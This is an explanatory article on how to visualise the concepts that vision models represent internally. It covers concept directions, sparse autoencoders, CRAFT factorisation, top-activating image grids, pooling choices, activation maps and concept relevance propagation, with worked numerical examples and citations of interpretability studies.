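# How to visualise what a concept in a vision model represents

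## Concepts inside a vision model and what a picture of one has to show

Concept visualisation uses images to find out which visual property a vision model represents at some point in its internal computation. A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a class name, a description or a list of numbers for other programs to use. In between, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Certain combinations of activations rise when the image contains, for example, stripes, water or a bird's tail. A concept is a visual property like these, as the model represents it. Researchers look for a model's concepts to explain its mistakes, compare it with other models, or check whether it recognises a boat by the boat itself or by the water around it.

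A picture of a concept is most often a grid of photographs. It can also be a coloured overlay, a synthetic image, or a photograph that a second network reconstructs from altered activations.

### From an image to a grid of activation vectors

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of many pattern detectors, often several hundred, and the network runs each one at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes the result as a cube of numbers in which two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the detector, or channel. Each cell of the cube is the activation of one neuron. The values of all channels at a single position form that position's activation vector. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels therefore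 holds 196 vectors of 512 numbers each.

The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), produces a similar grid in a different way. It cuts the image into square patches, multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Later layers mix information between positions. The sequence begins with an extra position, the [CLS] token, which corresponds to no part of the image. Its final vector represents the whole image, and the classification step uses only that vector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch positions plus [CLS]. In the base-size model, each of these 197 positions has a vector of 768 numbers.

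Every transformer layer can move information across the whole image, so the vector at a patch position may also describe other parts of the image. Some methods avoid this problem by cropping a small rectangle out of the image, enlarging it and feeding it to the model by itself. Researchers call these crops patches too.

### A concept as a direction

An activation vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction in this space as a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, the activation score of an image or patch for a concept is a dot product, calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the concept's direction and adding up the results.

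In a layer with only three channels, the direction for stripes might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). A patch with activations (3, 0, 4) would then score 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The table adds three more patches. Its last column gives the cosine similarity, which is the score divided by the length of the activation vector, since the direction has length 1. It measures only how closely the two vectors align.

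| Patch | Activations | Activation score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 4) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| B | (2, 5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| C | (0.3, 0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| D | (0, 9, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Patch D has the largest single activation of the four, but its component along the stripes direction is zero. The order of patches B and C depends on the measure. B has more of the concept in absolute terms, while C has more relative to its total activation, which is small but lies entirely along the stripes direction.

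The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the activation vector as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the input. The hypothesis is a working assumption and probably incomplete. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites work on concepts that fill a subspace of several dimensions or a curved surface. A single direction can capture such a concept only in part.

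A single neuron is also a direction, (0, 1, 0) in the example, but many neurons do not stand for a single concept. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to something the three have in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated visual properties is called polysemantic. The same network has a neuron that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. The images that activate it can look quite different, but they show forms of one concept. Someone who sees only photographs that activate a neuron has to work out whether they show several unrelated concepts or just one.

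The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a dedicated car detector, which combines windows above with wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

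A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a dot product of about 0.31 with each neighbour, even though neither neighbour is present. In a real model, the same effect would give an image with no stripes a small positive score for stripes.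 Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

### Three sources of directions

If neurons are unreliable units, we need another way to find directions that represent concepts. The oldest of the three usual methods starts from a concept that someone already has in mind. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets with a flat boundary in activation space. The concept activation vector is the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Some of their experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. However, even a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector, so Kim and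 colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random photographs. For each run they measure, for example, the share of zebra photographs whose zebra score rises when the activations are moved slightly along the vector. They discard the concept if that share does not differ reliably from one half.

Matrix factorisation needs no labelled examples. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, take all the images that the model assigns to one class, including the wrongly assigned ones, and feed crops of them to the model. Stacked as rows, the activation vectors of n crops form a matrix A with n rows and d columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

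A ≈ UW

Each of the k rows of W is a direction. U is an n × k matrix whose entry (i, j) is the coefficient of concept j in crop i, which serves as the activation score. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, concepts in a crop cannot cancel each other, and researchers have found that this tends to produce concepts that make sense to people. The method requires non-negative activations, and the user has to choose k. For a new image, one keeps W fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct its activation vector.

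An image's coefficient for a concept depends on which other concepts the factorisation has found, so it can differ from the dot product of the image's activations with that concept's direction. For example, the activations (0, 0, 5) have a dot product of 4 with the stripes direction from the example above. But if W also contains the direction (0, 0, 1), five times that direction rebuilds the activations exactly, and the coefficient for stripes is 0.

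A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activation vectors from a short list of ingredients. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f(x), and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

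f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W matrices and b constants to lower the sum of the squared error between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total size of the entries in f(x). The penalty drives most entries to zero, so only a few are active for any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of f(x) is its activation score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They obtained 49,152 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which is 64 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

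Superposition requires more directions than dimensions. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) draw on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that sparse coding can separate the overlapping concepts.

Factorisation and SAEs can both be described as dictionary learning, the search for a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts CRAFT and two earlier methods in this way. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most methods that work without labels fit this description and differ only in the constraints they put on the two matrices. A visualisation technique that needs only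 a direction and a column of scores therefore works with any of them.

Dictionary directions also seem easier for people to interpret than single neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 481 people on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. People found a common pattern more reliably in the images for dictionary directions than in those for single neurons, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

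### Why a direction has no name, and why a heat map does not supply one

A factorisation or an SAE outputs a table of numbers, with no names for the concepts it finds. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) named concepts such as "bluejay tail" and "sky background" themselves, after looking at the patches with the largest coefficients. A concept activation vector does come with a name, but the name describes the photographs that a researcher collected, and the vector may represent something else that those photographs share.

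Names that people give in this way can be wrong. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, for a concept of Brazil like the one they had found in CLIP. They found a direction that responded to Brazilian scenes, but in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, the images that activated it most were of lamps.

The heat map, the best-known tool for explaining vision models, does not help much here. In its usual form, it marks the pixels that most influenced the model's choice of class. Fel and colleagues give the example of an astronaut on the Moon whom a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. The heat map highlights part of the picture but does not explain the mistake. They write that such maps show "where the model looks but not what it sees". Their own concepts for the same image make sense of the error. These were dirt, which is common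 in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) likewise classifies explanations by whether they locate evidence or give its meaning. Kim and colleagues had already listed further weaknesses of heat maps for class decisions. Each map covers a single photograph, so viewers have to generalise for themselves, and other researchers had found that networks with randomised weights can produce maps similar to those of the trained network.

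### Four demands on a picture of a concept

A picture that stands in for a concept's missing name should be faithful to the model and readable. It should also cover the concept's variety and exclude properties that merely accompany the concept.

A picture of a concept is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, regardless of what the viewer expected to find. Fel and colleagues warn that the concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses to classify images. A hand-picked grid of attractive stripes would not be faithful, even if every viewer agreed on what it showed. According to Kondapaneni and colleagues, explanation methods generally give up some faithfulness to be simple enough for a person to follow.

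Colin and colleagues offer a usable definition of readability, which is that people can recognise a common visual pattern in a concept's images and pick out the same pattern in new ones. The second condition matters because a viewer can always find some pattern in nine photographs. Readability has to be tested with viewers, or at least with a stand-in validated against human judgements. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the usual technical measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, with a score for how well a language model could predict a concept's activations from a description of it. The technical measures correlated neither with that score nor with one another, so a dictionary can do well on them even if nobody can read its directions.

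A readable picture most easily misleads by showing too little variety. One of the CLIP directions that Stevens and colleagues examined responds to car crashes, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal in general. A grid of nine crashed cars would be clear, and every image would be a true example, but it would give the viewer too narrow an idea of the concept. A grid of cats alone would be even more misleading for the cat-and-car neuron, because it would hide that the neuron is polysemantic. Wider coverage usually makes a picture somewhat less readable, because the more forms it includes, the harder it is to see what they share.

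The requirement to exclude accompanying properties is the hardest to meet with photographs, because they always contain more than the concept. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two SAE directions that respond to nearly the same images and the same regions within them. One represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density, but a viewer could not tell which is which from the shared examples. The same problem arises when texture and colour occur together.

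It is also sometimes unclear which properties merely accompany a concept. Kim and colleagues trained a concept activation vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. If the vector encodes suits, a faithful picture of it should include them. A property is a mere accompaniment only if the activation score stays the same without it. This is hard to test with a collection of photographs, which seldom contains two images that differ only in that property.

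## Picking the images that activate a concept most

The most common way to visualise a concept is to show a grid of the images that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the ImageNet validation photographs through a convolutional network. For each channel they examined, they displayed the nine strongest activations next to the image patches that produced them. Showing nine examples rather than one gives some idea of how much the patterns that activate a channel can vary in appearance.

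The procedure has changed little since then:

1. Choose a probe set, the collection of images to search.
2. Decide whether to rank whole images, single positions within them, or crops.
3. Run everything through the model and compute activation scores for the concept.
4. If an image has one score per position, pool the scores into a single number.
5. Sort from highest to lowest.
6. Remove near-duplicates.
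7. Show the first k. (Here k counts images, not the concepts in a factorisation.)

### The probe set

A ranking can return only what the probe set contains. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested how much the choice of probe set matters by running Network Dissection on two labelled photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection names a neuron after the labelled object, part or texture that best overlaps the regions where the neuron is active. Of 123 strongly active neurons, 69 received very different names from the two collections. Both names could be right for a polysemantic neuron, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both named concepts. For the other 62, at least one name described something the neuron did not respond strongly to.

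Held-out images from the same source as the training data are a safe default because they resemble the images the model learned from. Images from other sources show whether an interpretation of the concept applies more widely, but the model may work poorly on them. Restricting the search to one class makes the image grid easier to read but hides what the direction responds to in other classes.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how large the probe set should be in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They gave the top five images for each SAE direction to a language model, which wrote a description of the concept. The descriptions improved as the probe set grew, but the gains diminished, especially beyond about 15,000 images. This result is an average over many directions, and a rare concept needs a larger probe set. If a concept appears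 in one photograph in 10,000, a probe set of 15,000 will contain one or two examples, and other images will fill the rest of the grid.

This usually shows in the scores. A steep drop after the second image suggests that only the first two show the concept. With an SAE, the scores may fall to exactly zero, which makes the rest of the grid arbitrary. It helps to print the score under each image, along with the direction's highest score on the dictionary's training data. If the best image in the probe set reaches only a small fraction of that maximum, the concept is probably missing from the set.

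### Whole images, positions or crops

Whole images preserve context, which suits a concept such as a type of scene, but they work badly for small details. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that SAE directions in early layers often respond at only a few patch positions, sometimes just one, so the viewer learns little from the full photograph. Its grids show the highest-scoring patches instead.

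Ranking positions takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives a score for every position in an image. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) did this with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, after training it to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. The layer studied divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of positions. For each direction, Sharma ranked every position in about 1,000 test photographs and kept the top 50, along with the photographs they came from.

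Seeing the surrounding photograph is important because the vector at a position depends on more than the square of image directly beneath it. When Sharma blurred only that square, the activation score fell by 0.31 on average across eight directions. Blurring the 3 by 3 block of squares around it lowered the score by 1.58, while blurring a block around a randomly chosen square lowered it by 0.29.

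Crops avoid this problem because a crop's score can depend only on what the viewer sees. They can also separate things that always occur together in full photographs. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a model to associate a small pink square with one species of duck, then put the square into every test photograph of that species. Ranking the whole photographs could not separate the square from the duck, but only some crops contained the square, and the top ten crops for one concept made the square obvious.

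Sixteen crops per photograph require sixteen passes through the model, and cropping misses concepts larger than a crop, such as the layout of a room. Crops can also be an unfamiliar kind of input for the model, since one 64 pixels wide becomes blurry when enlarged to 224. Both Fel and colleagues and Kondapaneni and colleagues defend the practice on the grounds that their models were trained on resized crops. If a model was not, its scores may reflect the blur or the cut-off edges. Warning signs include a grid whose images share little except blur and magnification, and a ranking that changes completely with the crop size.

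Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, object to crops for a different reason. Rectangles drawn on the pixels need not match the way the model divides up an image. Their method clusters the model's activations to find regions, cuts out each region, and runs it through the model again with everything outside it set to zero. The second pass removes information that the original activations had picked up from the surroundings. Fel and colleagues had rejected a similar step in an earlier method because filling in the surroundings with a constant value can introduce artefacts. Segments follow the object instead of cutting it in arbitrary places, as crops do, but they replace the natural pixels around it, which crops keep, with a background that no photograph has.

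### Turning many scores into one

Ranking whole images by scores computed at separate positions requires pooling each image's scores. Suppose two images have four positions each. In image A, the concept is strong at one position and absent elsewhere, with scores (0.9, 0, 0, 0). In image B, it is moderate everywhere, with scores (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4).

| Pooling | Image A | Image B | Ranked first |
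|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Mean | 0.225 | 0.4 | B |
| Softmax | 0.405 | 0.4 | A, barely |

Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which the weight of each score s is proportional to eˢ, so high scores count for more.

The maximum measures how strong the concept is at its strongest point in an image. It suits beaks and wheels, but one spurious high score can put an image at the top. The mean combines strength with area, which suits textures and skies. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the mean is the typical choice for SAE directions. But it can miss small concepts entirely. The image encoder of Google's Gemma 3, one of the vision models they study, outputs 4,096 positions per image. A score of 1 at a single position gives a mean of about 0.00024, while a faint score of 0.01 at every position gives a mean about forty times higher.

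*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) compares the three options on a related task, linking the directions for parts to the directions for whole images. The method recovered 89% of the correct links with the mean, 53% with softmax and 23% with the maximum. All the links it proposed with softmax were correct, as were about 90% of those it proposed with the mean and with the maximum. These results favour the mean for finding which parts belong to which wholes, but they don't measure how easy each grid would be for a person to read. For an unfamiliar concept, it is safest to make one grid with the mean and one with the maximum. If the grids differ sharply, the concept may well be a small detail.

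The order of averaging and scoring can also matter. It makes no difference for a plain dot product, but it can for an SAE, which sets negative values to zero. If the values at two positions are 3 and −3, averaging the activation vectors first gives a score of 0, while scoring each position first gives 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.5. Using a vision transformer's [CLS] vector avoids pooling because it gives one score per image, but that score doesn't show where in the image the concept appears.

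### CRAFT: crops, ranking and recursion

CRAFT, the factorisation method of Fel and colleagues, uses crops both to find concepts and to display them. It works on one class at a time and includes images the model wrongly assigns to that class, because leaving them out would hide the model's biases and failures, which are often the reason for visualising its concepts.

The next step is to cut the images into crops. Fel and colleagues describe random crops. Kondapaneni and colleagues, who reuse the method, take 16 evenly spaced 64×64-pixel squares from each 224×224 image and enlarge each square to the model's input size. For a convolutional network, they average the activations over all positions within the crop. For a vision transformer, they take the [CLS] vector. Both give each crop one activation vector.

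CRAFT then factorises the crops' activations into concept directions and coefficients. Because vision transformers have negative activations, Kondapaneni and colleagues use a variant for them that allows negative entries in the directions but not in the coefficients. Sorting the crops by their coefficient for one concept produces the grid for that concept. For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50, Fel and colleagues found concepts that look like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A grid of whole photographs would have shown most of these together. CRAFT can also produce a heat map for each concept.

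Studies differ in how many concepts and images they use. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class in their experiments, but the example in their released code uses 10, and they recommend supplying at least 500 images. Kondapaneni and colleagues also chose 10, as a compromise between reconstruction error and the amount of computation, and extracted them from 100 images per model.

Some of the resulting grids make no sense to a viewer. Fel and colleagues blame the choice of layer. By its final layer, a classifier has to bring the images of a class close enough together to separate them from other classes with a flat boundary. In the process, it may merge concepts that earlier layers kept apart. Their remedy is to repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer:

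1. Take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the unclear concept.
2. Compute their activations at an earlier layer.
3. Factorise those activations to get new directions, called sub-concepts.
4. Rank the crops for each sub-concept and show the top ones.

With 500 images and 16 crops from each, the first factorisation would use 8,000 crops and the second 800. The user can repeat the process for any sub-concept that is still unclear.

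Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one from a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The specialists succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The non-specialists succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts (p = 0.043). In another task, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. I would expect much of that preference anyway, because the crop came from the sub-concept, which covers a narrower set of crops than its parent.

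The recursive step seems to make grids a little more readable, but a split needs careful interpretation. The sub-concepts are directions in the *earlier* layer. They show that this layer distinguishes several kinds of image among those that score highly for the concept, though the later layer may treat them all alike. Kowal and colleagues point out that CRAFT cannot measure how much each sub-concept contributes to its parent.

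### One patch per image

Crops from the same photograph often look alike, and the evenly spaced ones overlap slightly at the edges. Crops from one photograph of a large expanse of water could fill half the grid for a water concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore keep only the crop with the highest coefficient from each image, which in effect ranks the images by maximum pooling over their crops.

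Some of Sharma's results show why such a rule is useful. For three of the eight directions in the results table, the top 50 patches all came from a single aircraft family, which was the Boeing 737 for one direction, the Dash 8 for another and the Boeing 747 for the third. The test set averages only about 14 photographs per family, so unless these families are much larger than average, the same photographs must appear several times in each list. Fifty patches from perhaps twenty aircraft are weaker evidence than the number of patches suggests. A limit of one patch per photograph would have brought in more photographs, and possibly other families.

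However, the rule does not guarantee variety. Nine photographs can show the same bird from the same angle, and a class with hundreds of images can still fill the grid. If one photograph contains two different forms of the concept, the rule also leaves out the weaker one.

Removing near-duplicates helps keep repeated shots of the same scene from filling the grid. A simple method goes down the ranking and skips any image that is too similar to one already chosen. It should measure similarity on the pixels or with a different model, since images can be close together in the layer under study precisely because they share the concept. With a strict similarity threshold, the grid shows a selection of high-scoring images rather than the highest-scoring ones, so the caption should give the threshold.

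### Why a coherent grid can still mislead

A grid of top images shows a tiny and unusual part of the data. Sharma's 50 patches are about 0.1% of the 49,000 positions in the test set, and the five images that Ferrando and colleagues use are a far smaller share of theirs. The highest scores tend to come from large, clean examples, which are the easiest to name. The weaker examples may be more mixed, and two models can have the same top images for a concept but score all the others differently.

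Researchers also select which concepts to display. From the 8,192 directions in an SAE, Sharma kept the 100 with the strongest top patches, then picked eight that were visually interpretable for closer study. Even among these eight, the direction for rear landing gear on the Boeing 737 also responded to the engine region, and one for fittings under the wing responded to other parts of the fuselage. Sharma calls the labels approximate and warns that they may miss subtler patterns. The typical direction in such an SAE is probably harder to interpret than the ones shown in published grids.

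The images that activate a concept most can look coherent even when the model has learned nothing. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with randomised weights and still got concepts, which grouped the crops mainly by colour. A grid of nine green crops might therefore represent vegetation, or only the colour statistics that survive in an untrained network. Running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model is a useful control, particularly when the images' most obvious similarity is colour.

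Probably the most common mistake is to take the main object for the concept when the model is responding to the background, or the reverse. Zeiler and Fergus give an early example from the fifth layer of their network, where they traced one channel's activations back to the pixels and found that it responded to grass in the background. The channel's nine patches seemed to have almost nothing in common because the foreground objects were all different, so someone with only the photographs could easily have called it polysemantic.

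The error is harder to notice when the foreground repeats as well. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a language model described a direction's top images as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When they added the direction to the vision model's activations for a blank image, the language model instead described a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries. Both the bird and the branches recur in the photographs, so a viewer can't tell from the grid alone which of them matters.

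To see how often this happens, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions for which the two kinds of description differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For the vision encoder of InternVL3, another model that accepts images and text, 125 of the 300 descriptions changed from a background to an animal when the language model worked from the top images. This happened even though the images had heat maps marking the active regions. When the researchers instead covered every inactive patch, the number was 19 in 300. The share across all directions is probably lower, and people might not make the same mistake as a language model.

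## Marking which part of the image the concept responds to

When every photograph in a grid shows a bird on a blossoming branch, marking the part of each image that the concept responds to can help show whether it responds to the bird or the branch. One kind of map marks the positions where the activation score is high, and the other marks the pixels that caused the score. The marked areas usually overlap in a convolutional network, but in a transformer they can be in completely different parts of the image.

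Score maps are coarse. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 14 by 14 positions. The last layer of many convolutional networks has only 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image. A bird's eye 8 pixels across fills at most a quarter of a 16-pixel patch and a sixteenth of a 32-pixel cell. The map cannot show where in the cell the eye was, even if its edges look smooth.

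### Cropping to the region a unit can see

Each position in a convolutional network depends on a limited square of the image, called its receptive field. The simplest way to localise a concept is to find the position with the highest score and crop the image to its receptive field.

The receptive field is much wider than the cell. Each convolutional layer widens it by the filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. In VGG16, which uses 3 by 3 filters, positions in the seventh convolutional layer are 4 pixels apart and each has a receptive field of 40 by 40 pixels. In the last convolutional layer, they are 16 pixels apart and the receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of the image. In the last layer of a ResNet50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the image.

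Cropping to the receptive field works well for early layers but returns almost the whole photograph for late ones. A tighter crop is often reasonable, because pixels near the centre of the field tend to matter most. In Sharma's blurring test, a block of 3 by 3 cells mattered most, which would be 96 pixels wide with 32-pixel cells.

Transformers have no such limit, but researchers often show the patch anyway. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), for example, takes the nine highest-scoring patches for each SAE direction and has a language model caption them. This makes sense in early layers, but in late layers the patch may have little to do with the score.

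### Enlarging the activation map and applying a threshold

A second method keeps the whole photograph and marks a region on it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use this procedure for a single channel:

1. Run the probe set through the model and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth gradients between neighbouring values. Place each value at the centre of its receptive field, so that the map lines up with the image.
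4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

For a direction that combines several channels, the first step records the dot product at each position instead, and the rest stays the same.

On a 14 by 14 map, 0.5% averages about one position per image. Most concepts are unevenly spread, so many images get no mark and a few get a large one. This is an advantage of using one threshold for the whole probe set. If a plotting tool rescales each map to its own maximum, every image gets a bright red spot, even when the concept is absent. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing every map by the score of the concept's average positive example and capping the result at 1.

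Bau and colleagues compare the marked regions with hand-drawn outlines for 1,197 visual labels. They divide the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, and count a channel as a detector for a label if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. A channel can therefore be named "lamp" even if its mask doesn't outline lamps.

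A single channel is often a poor map of a concept. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) found that the channel that best fits a concept varies between images, so they use a weighted sum of all the channels in a layer. On a ResNet50, 23% of the total brightness of their maps fell inside the labelled object, compared with 20% and 18% for two methods that rely on single channels. For parts of objects, the figure was only 6% or 7% for all three methods. Parts cover few pixels, which explains some of the drop, but the maps' coarse cells probably contribute too.

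### Scoring each position of a transformer

An SAE trained on a transformer's patch vectors gives each patch its own score for each direction. Lim and colleagues pass all 196 patch vectors of an image through their SAE and take the scores for one direction, which form a 14 by 14 map. They then multiply each patch of the photograph by its score, so that inactive patches turn black. One direction is active on the hen in two photographs of different styles. Other directions are active on yellow areas or a net.

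Stevens and colleagues also run the procedure in reverse. The viewer marks some patches of a photograph, and the program adds up their SAE scores, lists the strongest directions and shows other images that activate them. This is useful when a region is puzzling and the viewer does not yet know which concepts the model detects there.

The meaning of these maps is less clear. Lim and colleagues take their vectors from the eleventh of twelve layers, after the positions have exchanged information many times. The published hen examples also show interpretable directions selected from the ten strongest in each image. Elisha and colleagues restrict their maps to convolutional networks. They call localised concept explanations for vision transformers an open challenge because positions no longer correspond reliably to places in the image.

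### Tracing the score back to pixels

Attribution methods estimate which pixels caused a score. Some cover parts of the image and measure the score again. Others use gradients, which measure how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Both are usually applied to a class score, but they can be applied in the same way to a concept's activation score.

The usual software cannot efficiently compute gradients for CRAFT's coefficients, because they come from a search for the best non-negative fit. Fel and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to avoid retracing that search. The best fit satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating them shows how the coefficients change with the activations. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradient from the activations to the pixels. Methods that cover parts of the image do not need the gradient and only have to solve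 for the coefficients again for each covered version of the image.

A concept's coefficient depends on the other concepts in the dictionary, so its map does too. Suppose the stripes direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activations are (3, 0, 5). If stripes is the only concept, its coefficient is 5.8, and increasing either the first or the third channel raises it. If the dictionary also contains (0, 0, 1), the best fit is 5 units of stripes and 1 unit of the other concept. Increasing the third channel further now raises only the other concept's coefficient, so pixels that affected the stripes coefficient only through that channel disappear from the stripes map.

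CRAFT's maps can help people predict a network's answers. Fel and colleagues used explanations to teach participants this task, then divided their accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations. For huskies and wolves, the ratio was 1.38 with concept crops alone and 1.53 with both crops and maps. For leaves, adding the maps raised it only from 1.12 to 1.15, and for two species of fox neither version helped.

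The same approach works for SAE directions. *SALVE* (2025) traces two such directions in a vision transformer back to the image, producing maps that cover a church and a springer spaniel. The maps are weak evidence that the directions represent those objects, because a map for almost anything tied to the class would cover the main object.

### Relevance to a decision

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the pixels that contributed to a particular decision through a particular concept. The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the neurons of the layer before, then continues layer by layer back to the pixels. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed.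 If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its total, they receive 4 and 2.

Concept relevance propagation adds a filter:

1. Start from the score of one class, such as "dog".
2. Pass relevance backwards to the layer that contains the concept.
3. Set the relevance of every channel to zero except the one for the concept, such as "fur".
4. Pass what remains back to the pixels.

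The map now shows where fur counted towards "dog", and its values add up to fur's total contribution. The calculation takes one backward pass. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, an ordinary class heat map mainly marks the head. The filtered maps separate a red spot and a black eye on the head from dots on the body and stripes on the wings. Each concept in these examples is a single channel, so a direction that combines several channels would need an extra layer to compute its score.

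Relevance can differ sharply between concepts whose activation maps look alike. Achtibat and colleagues compared four channels of a VGG16 that all respond to buttons or keys. On photographs of remote controls and laptops, the channels' activations partly overlapped. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little or no relevance to either class but was important for "typewriter keyboard".

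The same distinction applies to choosing images for a grid. Ranking by activation finds the images where the concept is strongest, while ranking by relevance finds those where it contributed most to a chosen class. Achtibat and colleagues examined several channels that a VGG16 used to recognise safes. The images with the highest activation suggested that the channels respond to white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed written characters, because many training photographs of safes carry a watermark. One of these channels also helped the model recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs.

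The activation grid gave a good general description of the channel, because letters, whiskers and threads are all white strokes, although Achtibat and colleagues take such cases as a reason to distrust rankings by activation. The relevance grids showed what the model used the channel for in each class. Activation is therefore the better starting point for learning what a direction represents, while relevance is more useful for tracing a mistake. Computing relevance also requires a decision to explain, and a model such as DINOv2 makes none until someone adds a classifier.

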